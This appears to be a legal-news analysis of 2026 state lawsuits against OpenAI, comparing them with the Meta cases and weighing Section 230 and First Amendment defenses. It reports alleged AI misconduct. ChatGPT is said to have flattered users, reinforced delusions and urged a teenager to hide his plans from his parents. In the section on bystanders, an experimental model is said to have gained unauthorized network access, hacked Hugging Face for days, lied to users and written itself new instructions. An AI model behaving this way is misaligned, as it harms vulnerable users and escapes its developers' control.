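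Florida had lost a similar dispute in 2025, when a federal judge kept its suit against Snapchat in federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). In September 2026 the federal court sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court because it had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims that merely rely on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The court also found that COPPA does not displace state law so completely that Florida's claim counts as a federal one.

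The decision gives other states a way to use COPPA's rules without going to federal court, although judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. Florida still has to prove that OpenAI actually knew it was collecting data from children under 13. The states suing Meta had a report to Mark Zuckerberg that estimated how many children were on Instagram. Florida mostly points to widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, which is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew.

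### Florida asks for a ban

On 28 September, Florida returned to the state court in Highlands County with a much bigger request, asking the judge to stop OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the request is part of the June case.

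Both demands go further than the Meta cases. The Meta settlement limits when teenagers can use Instagram but lets them keep their accounts, and no court told Meta to stop developing products. The June complaint had asked for narrower orders, such as one requiring parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13.

The Snapchat case suggests that a ban for minors will be hard to get. The federal judge refused to order Snapchat to comply with a Florida law that keeps younger children off certain platforms and restricts teenagers, because the law was probably unconstitutional. Florida is now relying on a general consumer protection statute, and the state judge can reach a different conclusion. But a ban under that statute would affect a 15-year-old who wants to use ChatGPT in much the same way.

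### The 42-state investigation

On 12 June 2026, eleven days after Florida sued, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* and Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) both report that the coalition has 42 members. The December letter also had 42 signatories, but the two groups may not be the same.

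The coalition wants documents about advertising, user engagement and retention, minors, seniors, health data and OpenAI's internal policies, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. It is also asking about sycophancy. The questions about engagement resemble those in the Instagram investigation, in which the states looked for evidence that Meta had put time spent on its apps ahead of users' safety. The questions about seniors and health data reflect how people use ChatGPT, since someone who would never post about a medical problem on Facebook may describe it to a chatbot in detail.

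New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation into OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Colorado also helped take Meta to trial in Oakland. OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would "engage constructively with their offices".

The timing probably gave the states some leverage. OpenAI had reportedly filed confidentially for an initial public offering a few days earlier, and a company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to resolve a major investigation quickly.

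New York and its partners are seeking internal documents before deciding whether to sue, the approach that worked against Meta. Florida instead sued quickly, in June. If the coalition's subpoena produces documents like Meta's surveys, later suits could be much better supported than Florida's was at filing.

In August, Iowa led 15 attorneys general in demanding that OpenAI explain a security incident involving one of its experimental models. In October, four months after the subpoena, Iowa and seven other states went to court.

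## What do the eight states accuse OpenAI of, and what comes from the Meta cases?

The eight states accuse OpenAI of assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe although it encourages suicide, violence and delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and poses as a friend to teenagers. The core of the case comes from the Meta cases, in which the states argued that Meta had lied about safety and designed its product to take advantage of young people. The states had to rework the design argument because ChatGPT has no feed to scroll. They also added accusations with no real counterpart in the Meta cases, including that OpenAI's models broke into other companies' computers.

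### Who sued, and where

Brenna Bird of Iowa, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska and JB McCuskey of West Virginia announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports Kobach as saying that attorneys general had coordinated lawsuits before, including over tobacco and opioids, but rarely gathered to announce one. He also said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills on the subject have not had a committee vote.

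All but one of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, the exception being Arizona's, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Their states have about 24 million residents, roughly 7 percent of the country. The coalition against Meta was much larger. By October 2023, 42 attorneys general had sued or were suing the company, according to GoWatertown's *Jackley joins 41 states in suing Meta over social media platforms* (2023).

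The number may be low because it is early; New York and its partners subpoenaed OpenAI only in June. Later in October, Texas also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas and Florida together have more than twice as many residents as the eight. Neither joined the multistate settlement with Meta, so the states suing OpenAI are not just a subset of the Meta coalition.

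At least seven of the eight states had sued Meta first. Five were plaintiffs in the joint federal case and are named in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that ended it. Arkansas had sued in its own courts in 2023. Iowa did not sue until April 2026, less than five months before the settlement. Montana joined the settlement but may not have sued, since the deal also resolved "other claims by the settling states", according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice.

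The five states from the federal case against Meta sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bird said separate suits let each attorney general use their own state's law. That does not explain much, because the federal case also included claims under each state's law. Hilgers said he wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury, but that reason would not apply in Iowa, where a judge decides these cases alone.

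The lack of a federal claim probably matters more. In the Meta case, the COPPA claim let the federal court hear the state claims too. News reports mention no COPPA claim in the October suits. Without a federal claim, a state usually cannot bring a consumer protection case in federal court, even against an out-of-state company. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen.

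Separate suits also spread the risk. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 protected infinite scroll, every state in the joint case lost that part of its unfairness claim at once. A similar ruling by an Idaho judge would affect only Idaho's case. But each state has to get its own case to trial, and a trial over Montana's claims alone would put far less pressure on OpenAI than the Oakland trial put on Meta.

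### What OpenAI allegedly did

The states probably shared a draft. Iowa and Nebraska describe ChatGPT's manner in almost the same terms, and Levy attributes the claim that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market to the lawsuits in general. But the states did not all emphasize the same things.

Nebraska accuses OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT is a safe tool that puts safety first, according to the announcement in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). That safety claim is vague, much like Meta's promise of a "safe and supportive community", which Gonzalez Rogers thought proved little by itself. More specifically, the states allege that OpenAI led people to think it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety for profit, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In discovery, the states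 can find out how long OpenAI tested each model, what its staff found and whether it released the model anyway, then compare the answers with what it told the public.

The states also accuse OpenAI of not adequately disclosing risks it knew about, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Opsahl reports that Iowa complains in its petition of missing warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors. Iowa may find this harder to prove than a false statement, because its law requires proof that a company intended consumers to rely on an omission.

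The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then abused that trust by reinforcing users' delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping them plan attacks, including mass shootings, Platformer reported. Nebraska says the chatbot feigns human compassion, and Bird called it a "fake friend".

Iowa bases part of its case on private lawsuits by parents, apparently those over the deaths of Adam Raine and Sam Nelson. Florida's complaint also describes these deaths. Iowa does not need an Iowan victim to win a deception claim, but Hilgers told reporters that he wanted a jury to determine "what the Nebraska harm was", which will require evidence about Nebraskans.

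Arizona's most distinctive allegation, as Levy reported it, is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Raine to hide a sign of his plans is an example. If Arizona can show that this happens regularly, the allegation may be the most persuasive in the eight suits, because parents can't help a child they don't know is in danger, and ChatGPT would be part of the reason they don't know.

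Nebraska makes the broadest allegation. It cites a "growing body of research" that ChatGPT harms critical thinking, a claim that could cover almost anyone who uses it for homework. But a student whose essays get worse over a year would struggle to show that ChatGPT was responsible, and many products make people lazier without breaking the law.

Bird also used Altman's words against the company. Altman had told Politico earlier in October that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to make their own choices. Bird said the attorneys general refused to accept that. The remark sounds callous, but it is not a false statement about safety, and it is more candid than the assurances the states are suing over.

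It also resembles a legal defense, because Iowa's test for unfairness weighs a practice's benefits against the injury, and OpenAI can point to very many satisfied users. McCuskey said at the same event that AI would cure cancer, which somewhat helps the company on this point.

### The statutes and the relief

All eight states rely on their consumer protection laws. Nebraska cites its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. The design code passed in 2025, too late for Nebraska's 2023 suit against Meta. It gives Nebraska a claim about design that does not depend on the general ban on unfair practices. OpenAI may dispute whether lawmakers meant the code to cover a chatbot's agreeable manner.

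The states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and protect users better, along with civil penalties and damages, Xinhua reported. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $50,000 per violation. Iowa allows up to $40,000, and the usual limit in Arizona, Arkansas and Kansas is $10,000, so the figure probably comes from a more specialized law, such as Nebraska's design code.

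Radar Digital also lists a demand that OpenAI delete user data. The equivalent term in the Meta settlement covers only data that Meta collects to check ages. The demand would be a much greater burden on OpenAI if it extended to models trained on the data. There is some precedent for that, since in 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

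The most unusual request concerns models that OpenAI has not released. According to Xinhua, some of the states want to restrict the company's development of self-improving AI unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. A self-improving model modifies itself or helps build its successors. The concern is that a flaw in one version could carry over to the next before anyone notices. Florida made a similar demand about two weeks earlier.

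A judge would have trouble granting the request. The states would have to connect unreleased models with something OpenAI told or sold to consumers. The judge would also have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and researchers have no agreed test for it. New Mexico did not get the monitor it wanted for Meta because of a similar lack of clear measures.

The request could still be useful in negotiations, since OpenAI might agree to outside testing of its most advanced models in order to settle.

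### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and added that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

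The company also gave figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy. By comparison, Meta's settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is addictive, at least for the typical teenager. But an average can hide a small group who talk to it for hours every night, and the states are most worried about those users. The figures also do little to rebut the claim that ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, because a teenager needs only a minute or two to ask whether two drugs are safe to take together.

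OpenAI said it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Fortune pointed out that Meta made a similar appeal after it settled. But Meta had already agreed to limits on its own apps when it asked its rivals to adopt them.

### Which Meta case did the press have in mind?

Reporters immediately connected the suits with Meta, but not always with the same case. The Associated Press report in Fortune cited the $18 billion settlement as a sign that coordinated state lawsuits against technology companies "have borne fruit". Newsroom America's introduction to its republished version of Platformer's report referred to "a consumer protection playbook that won $942 million from Meta". That figure combines the jury's verdict and the judge's later order in New Mexico.

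The October suits look more like New Mexico's case, since each state sued alone, in its own court and under its own law. But more than half of the $942 million came from the public nuisance claim rather than consumer protection law, and Nebraska's announcement does not mention a nuisance claim.

The two comparisons also suggest very different sums. Meta guaranteed the settling states roughly $40 per resident. At that rate, OpenAI would pay the eight states a little under $1 billion in total. New Mexico's award is about $440 per resident, or more than $10 billion for the eight states. Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling, so the higher figure is less certain.

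Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken" against an AI company. His firm represents families suing technology companies, so he has an interest in the outcome. But he is probably right, because Florida was the only state that had sued OpenAI before October.

### How the complaints compare

The case against Meta combined a harmful design with false assurances to parents, as the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Ready for Meta Trial to Begin Tuesday* (2026) summarized it. The accusation against OpenAI has the same two halves, but the details differ:

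| Element | Against Meta | Against OpenAI | Carried over, adapted or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Facebook and Instagram are safe for young people | ChatGPT is safe, and OpenAI tests it adequately | Carried over |
| Harmful design feature | Infinite scroll, notifications and other features that prolong use | Constant agreement and simulated compassion, which win users' trust | Adapted |
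| Internal knowledge | Meta's own research documented harm to teenagers | OpenAI could foresee the harm and undermined safety for profit | Adapted |
| Minors' data | Meta collected data from children under 13 without parental consent | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes not in their parents | Adapted |
| Victims | Children and teenagers who used the apps | Minors, adults and people who never used ChatGPT | New for adults and outsiders |
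| Source of the harmful text | Mostly other users | ChatGPT itself | New |
| Court | One joint federal case, plus separate state cases | Eight state courts | Adapted |
| Relief | Changes to the apps and money | Changes to ChatGPT, money and limits on self-improving models | New for the limits on models |

Iowa sued both companies within about six months, so its two cases illustrate what the states could reuse. In April, Attorney General Brenna Bird accused Meta of giving Instagram age ratings such as 12+ and telling consumers that it contained only "infrequent" or "mild" sexual content and drug references. She said hardcore pornography was readily accessible there (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Meta for Harming Iowa Children*, 2026). In October, she accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it endangered children.

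In both cases, Bird basically argues that the company made a reassuring claim about its product and the product did not match it. The claim against Meta should be easier to prove because an investigator can open an Instagram account, search for pornography and compare the results with the age rating. "Safe" is not defined as clearly as an age rating, and ChatGPT may answer the same question well one day and badly the next.

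The states also have weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew. Meta had documented the harms internally, as the Virginia Attorney General emphasized. The states say only that ChatGPT's risks were foreseeable, which doesn't prove that OpenAI foresaw them and lied.

The Meta and OpenAI cases both include allegations about minors' data, but the COPPA claim was about what Meta did with the data of children under 13, while Arizona is more concerned about what happens to teenagers who tell only a chatbot about their problems.

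### From scrolling to sycophancy

The states' most important change from the Meta cases was to target sycophancy and simulated friendship instead of features that prolong scrolling. Infinite scroll harms users by taking up their time, whatever the videos are about, while sycophancy harms them through the content of the answers and the trust that leads users to act on them.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers highly when the chatbot agrees with them. This training can therefore make a model more likely to agree with its users. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her friends secretly hate her. A good friend might ask what happened or suggest that she talk to them. A sycophantic chatbot may tell her that her feelings make sense and that she deserves better friends. She feels understood and comes to trust the chatbot, so she returns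 the next evening with something more serious.

The states still make the older argument about time. They allege that the trust OpenAI builds also leads people to spend longer talking to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua. This gives them two ways to argue that the design is harmful. If a jury accepts that teenagers spend only 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, the states can still argue that those minutes are dangerous.

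But agreeableness is harder to attack than infinite scroll. Most people want a chatbot to be friendly, and someone who has just lost a parent may benefit from a kind reply. Agreeableness is also a matter of degree. A court can order Meta to hide like counts, and anyone with a teenager's account can check whether it has obeyed. If a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, someone would have to decide how much agreeableness to allow and then test thousands of conversations.

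Kansas considered a more direct approach. SB 405 would have made it illegal to train a chatbot to simulate human relationships or form emotional bonds with users, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*. The bill would also have banned chatbots from posing as healthcare providers or encouraging suicide or isolation. Lawmakers held a committee hearing in February 2026 but did not advance the bill.

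OpenAI can use the bill's failure to argue that Kansas would not have needed a new law if existing law already banned simulated friendship, and that Kobach is now asking a court for something lawmakers did not pass. The attorney general's office can respond that it described the bill at the time as an addition to powers that were already broad. Legislatures also let bills die for many reasons, so courts usually don't infer much from a bill's failure.

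Kansas's existing statute fits sycophancy surprisingly well, because its list of unconscionable circumstances includes misleading opinions and taking advantage of vulnerable consumers. If ChatGPT endorses a man's paranoid delusions, Kansas can argue that both apply. OpenAI would reply that the statute covers how a company deals with its customers and was never meant to apply to each answer a chatbot gives.

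### Adults, bystanders and the chatbot's own words

The states sued Meta over harm to children and teenagers. Their claims against OpenAI also cover harm to adults, which makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that users could have avoided the harm. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument from Meta partly because the case was about minors. The states' best reply is that some adults cannot protect themselves either, because someone who is delusional is unlikely to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing the delusion.

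Some of the alleged victims never used ChatGPT, including people whom users attacked and companies that OpenAI's models allegedly hacked. In July, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Nebraska joined Iowa and other states in writing to Altman about the hacking in August, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Archived News*.

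The October suits cover everything from ChatGPT's design to OpenAI's rogue agents, according to *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI's models hacked into companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident.

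The hacking allegations fit awkwardly into a consumer protection case, because Hugging Face was not a consumer deceived by an advertisement and OpenAI was not selling the experimental model to the public. The states need to connect the hacking to something consumers bought or used. Their claim that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing could provide that connection, since a company that loses control of a model in testing may not be as careful as it claims. OpenAI can respond that parents choosing a homework tool don't care how the company tests unreleased models, though some might after a summer of news about rogue AI.

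A public nuisance claim, like the ones New Mexico brought against Meta and Florida against OpenAI, would suit these harms better because the victims do not have to be customers.

The last difference is that ChatGPT writes the text that allegedly does the harm, while most of the harmful posts on Instagram came from other users. ChatGPT's authorship makes some things easier for the states. If a teenager saved the conversation, a jury can read exactly what ChatGPT told them, whereas the states suing Meta had to rely on surveys and experts to show what years of scrolling had done. But a bad answer, such as a wrong one about drugs, is not automatically a deceptive trade practice, because it does not advertise ChatGPT.

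The states also reverse one of their main arguments from the Meta cases, that the apps were harmful regardless of what people posted. Their case against OpenAI is mostly about the content of the conversations.

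## Do Section 230 and the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's answers?

Section 230 probably does not protect ChatGPT's answers, because it covers only content that someone else provides and ChatGPT writes its own. The First Amendment is a bigger problem for the states. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and the states want judges to order changes to that output. Neither defense helps OpenAI much with its own false statements about safety.

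### Who provides a chatbot's answers?

To use Section 230 against the states, OpenAI would have to establish three things:

1. ChatGPT is an "interactive computer service", the statute's term for websites, apps and similar services.
2. The states' claims treat OpenAI as the publisher or speaker of ChatGPT's answers.
3. Someone other than OpenAI provided the content of those answers.

OpenAI should have no trouble meeting the first requirement for Section 230 protection, that it provides an interactive computer service. The second requirement, that the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the content, was the main dispute in the Meta cases, since everyone agreed that users had written most of the posts. A claim that blames OpenAI for a particular answer meets this requirement, but a claim that OpenAI lied in an advertisement does not.

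OpenAI is weakest on the third requirement. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (quoted in the law review article *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*). OpenAI therefore loses the protection if it helped create an answer, even if others helped too.

OpenAI could argue that the real providers of ChatGPT's answers are the people who wrote the text it was trained on, which it merely "remixes." According to an article in the Daily Journal, this argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange words they have come across. For example, a novelist who learned to write from other people's books is still the author of the novel.

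The argument that ChatGPT only remixes other people's writing looks especially weak for the conversations in the states' complaints. ChatGPT was responding to Adam Raine's own plans, which nobody on the internet had written about. The argument is more plausible when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page. If that page gives the wrong dose of a drug, the error came from the page's author.

OpenAI could also argue that users provide the content through their prompts. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that some courts do not hold a company responsible for output based on user input if its algorithm is "content neutral". Those cases mostly involved software that sorts or matches what users post. In 2008, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a roommate-finding site for what users typed into a blank comments box, but not for requiring them to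 answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation.

ChatGPT also starts with a blank text box, but it writes a reply to what the user enters. A man might type that he suspects his mother is poisoning him, but ChatGPT writes the reply telling him he is right, and the states are suing over that reply.

The argument from prompts is stronger when users deliberately trick the chatbot. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately bypasses its reasonable safeguards. The same article quotes Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and its users as "some kind of co-creators". Co-creation would not obviously protect OpenAI under Section 230, because the law's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. It could still help the company argue that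 it did nothing unfair.

### What courts have said about AI and Section 230

The closest ruling so far is about advertisements. Scammers used ads on Facebook and Instagram to draw people into investment groups that promoted a Chinese penny stock, and they allegedly used Meta's AI tools to make different versions of the ads. The victims sued Meta. In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to apply Section 230, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He wrote that Meta had allegedly participated "by literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text", as quoted in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026).

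The same month, Meta won on Section 230 in a second case about the same kind of scam, because those plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms amplified the ads. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) covers both cases. They suggest that a company keeps its protection when its software spreads other people's material, but risks losing it if the software writes some of that material.

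| Case | What the software did | Did Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024) | Moderated users' posts | Yes |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Amplified scammers' ads | Yes |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Generated text and images for scammers' ads | No, if the allegations are true |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025) | Wrote messages to a teenager | The court did not decide |

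A client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring is the source for *Ryan* and also discusses *Bouck*. The *Bouck* ruling is limited as a precedent because Seeborg was deciding only whether the victims had alleged enough to continue, and the court later dismissed their case under federal securities law. But ChatGPT contributes far more to its answers than Meta's tools did in *Bouck*, where the scammers supplied the scheme and the tools only varied its presentation.

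Volokh also discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). OpenAI, however, reportedly raised Section 230 as a defense in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents.

OpenAI has a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta had. Judge Gonzalez Rogers protected infinite scroll because a fix would have meant publishing fewer posts by other people. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic would change only what OpenAI's own software writes. The eight state courts may not have to choose between her reading of Section 230 and the narrower one in Massachusetts, because both require that the content come from someone else. Section 230 may still cover web pages that ChatGPT quotes, and perhaps some material in the custom chatbots that users build and share.

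Section 230 is also hard to combine with OpenAI's First Amendment defense. The more OpenAI insists that ChatGPT's answers are its own speech, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. A federal appeals court used similar logic in 2024 when it let some claims proceed against TikTok over harmful videos shown to a child. The court reasoned that a feed arranged by an algorithm can be the platform's own creation, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

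### Is a chatbot's output speech?

OpenAI has already raised a First Amendment defense against a private plaintiff, a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University. In October 2026 she told a federal court that free speech protections do not shield the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will raise the same defense against the states.

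The most direct First Amendment argument for protecting ChatGPT's answers is that they are OpenAI's speech. This argument has three premises: written sentences are speech, OpenAI speaks through ChatGPT because its staff decide how the model should behave, and a state cannot punish speech for its content without meeting a very demanding test.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because nobody at OpenAI chooses a particular answer or reads it before the user does. But OpenAI publishes detailed rules about what its models should say, and a video game developer has free speech rights even though software generates what the player sees.

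A ruling on social media feeds offers some help here. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds and notifications for minors. Meta, TikTok and Google had argued that their feeds were their own expression. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), Davila compared a feed to "a mirror" showing users their own interests, and contrasted it with the moral judgments in the companies' community guidelines. The companies have appealed.

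If a court treated ChatGPT the same way, some answers would look much more like OpenAI's speech than others. ChatGPT applies OpenAI's judgment when it refuses to help someone build a bomb, but looks more like Davila's mirror when it agrees with whatever a deluded user believes. OpenAI would also have to defend as its own expression the kind of GPT-4o responses it called "disingenuous" in 2025.

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, argued in 2025 that courts had dismissed earlier suits blaming music, films, television and video games for suicides and other harm (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, George Mason University slide deck, 2026). Unlike those works, a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. The First Amendment does not always protect speech directed at one person. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free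 speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself when she was a teenager.

A chatbot company can instead rely on the rights of its users. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans had a right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad, without deciding that the foreign senders had any rights. By that reasoning, it may not matter whether a chatbot or its company is a speaker. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE calls AI an "integral and pervasive tool" for communicating and finding information.

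This argument is strong for most uses of ChatGPT, such as asking about history or the news, but weak for the worst messages in the complaints, since few people would defend a teenager's right to receive encouragement to hide a suicide plan. It becomes stronger again if a state seeks an order that would affect millions of other conversations.

Plaintiffs reply that a chatbot's output is a product's behavior. A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating the next word or part of a word. On this view, a dangerous answer is a malfunction, like a car accelerating by itself, and the First Amendment does not apply. The obvious objection is that people read the words and act on their meaning, however the software produced them.

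Courts have had trouble separating ideas from products before. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after two readers relied on it and became severely ill. It said that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it said aeronautical charts are different because people use them as technical tools, like a compass. ChatGPT's answer could be much like a book if the question is about the meaning of life, but more like a chart if it is about the safe dose of a sedative.

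### What *Garcia* decided

The best-known ruling on this question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the company and Google. Both asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds.

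Conway largely refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind both Character.AI and ChatGPT. But she accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, as the National Law Review notes, and OpenAI could use that part of the ruling in its own defense.

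The ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, though people often describe it as holding that chatbots have no free speech rights. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, as FIRE quotes her, and an Associated Press report in The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), added "at least for now". She could have changed her mind after seeing evidence about how the model worked. She also deferred any defense that treated the companies as publishers, according to Quinn Emanuel, and did not have to decide how much protection the output would get if it was speech.

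Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal, and FIRE supported the request. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court resolved the question. The ruling does not bind other judges, so a state judge in Idaho or Nebraska could reject its reasoning.

### Private suits since *Garcia*

*Raine v. OpenAI*, the California suit by Adam Raine's parents, has apparently not produced a ruling on either defense. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI mainly denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

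The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court. The suit includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case while a related state case continued, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The ruling concerned overlapping lawsuits and did not settle whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. But the judge, Seeborg, had ruled against Meta in *Bouck* a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have a hard time using Section 230 as a defense in his court.

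The Florida State University case could bring a clearer answer. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A judge who agreed that it had no such duty could dismiss the suit without addressing free speech. Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggested that those cases might let courts decide definitively whether chatbot conversations are protected speech.

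Defamation suits have reached later stages. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 after ChatGPT made false statements about a man. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's disclaimers, which it said meant that no reasonable person would take the output as fact. That victory could now be awkward for OpenAI, because the eight states allege that it falsely promoted ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI will not want to defend that description in one court while arguing in another that users should not take ChatGPT's answers as fact.

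In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation suit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). He says Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and he cites the chatbot itself as his source. The judge would not "discount the possibility" that the AI could understand its own programming, according to Claims Journal (2026), and left several novel questions for later. The ruling mostly shows that a plaintiff in Delaware needs little to get past this stage. Chatbots often invent explanations of how they work, so the states would be unwise to rely on ChatGPT's account of OpenAI's intentions.

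### False statements about safety

OpenAI's advertisements don't get full First Amendment protection, even if ChatGPT's answers do. The Supreme Court has held since 1980 that commercial speech must at least be truthful and concern a lawful activity to get constitutional protection. A state can therefore penalize a company for misleading customers without meeting the demanding test that applies to, say, political speech.

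Suppose OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, but its own tests show that the safeguards often fail in long conversations. The state would be suing over what OpenAI told parents, and would use ChatGPT's conversations only as evidence that the statement was false. The Supreme Court accepted the use of speech as evidence in 1993, when it ruled that prosecutors could use a defendant's words to prove his motive.

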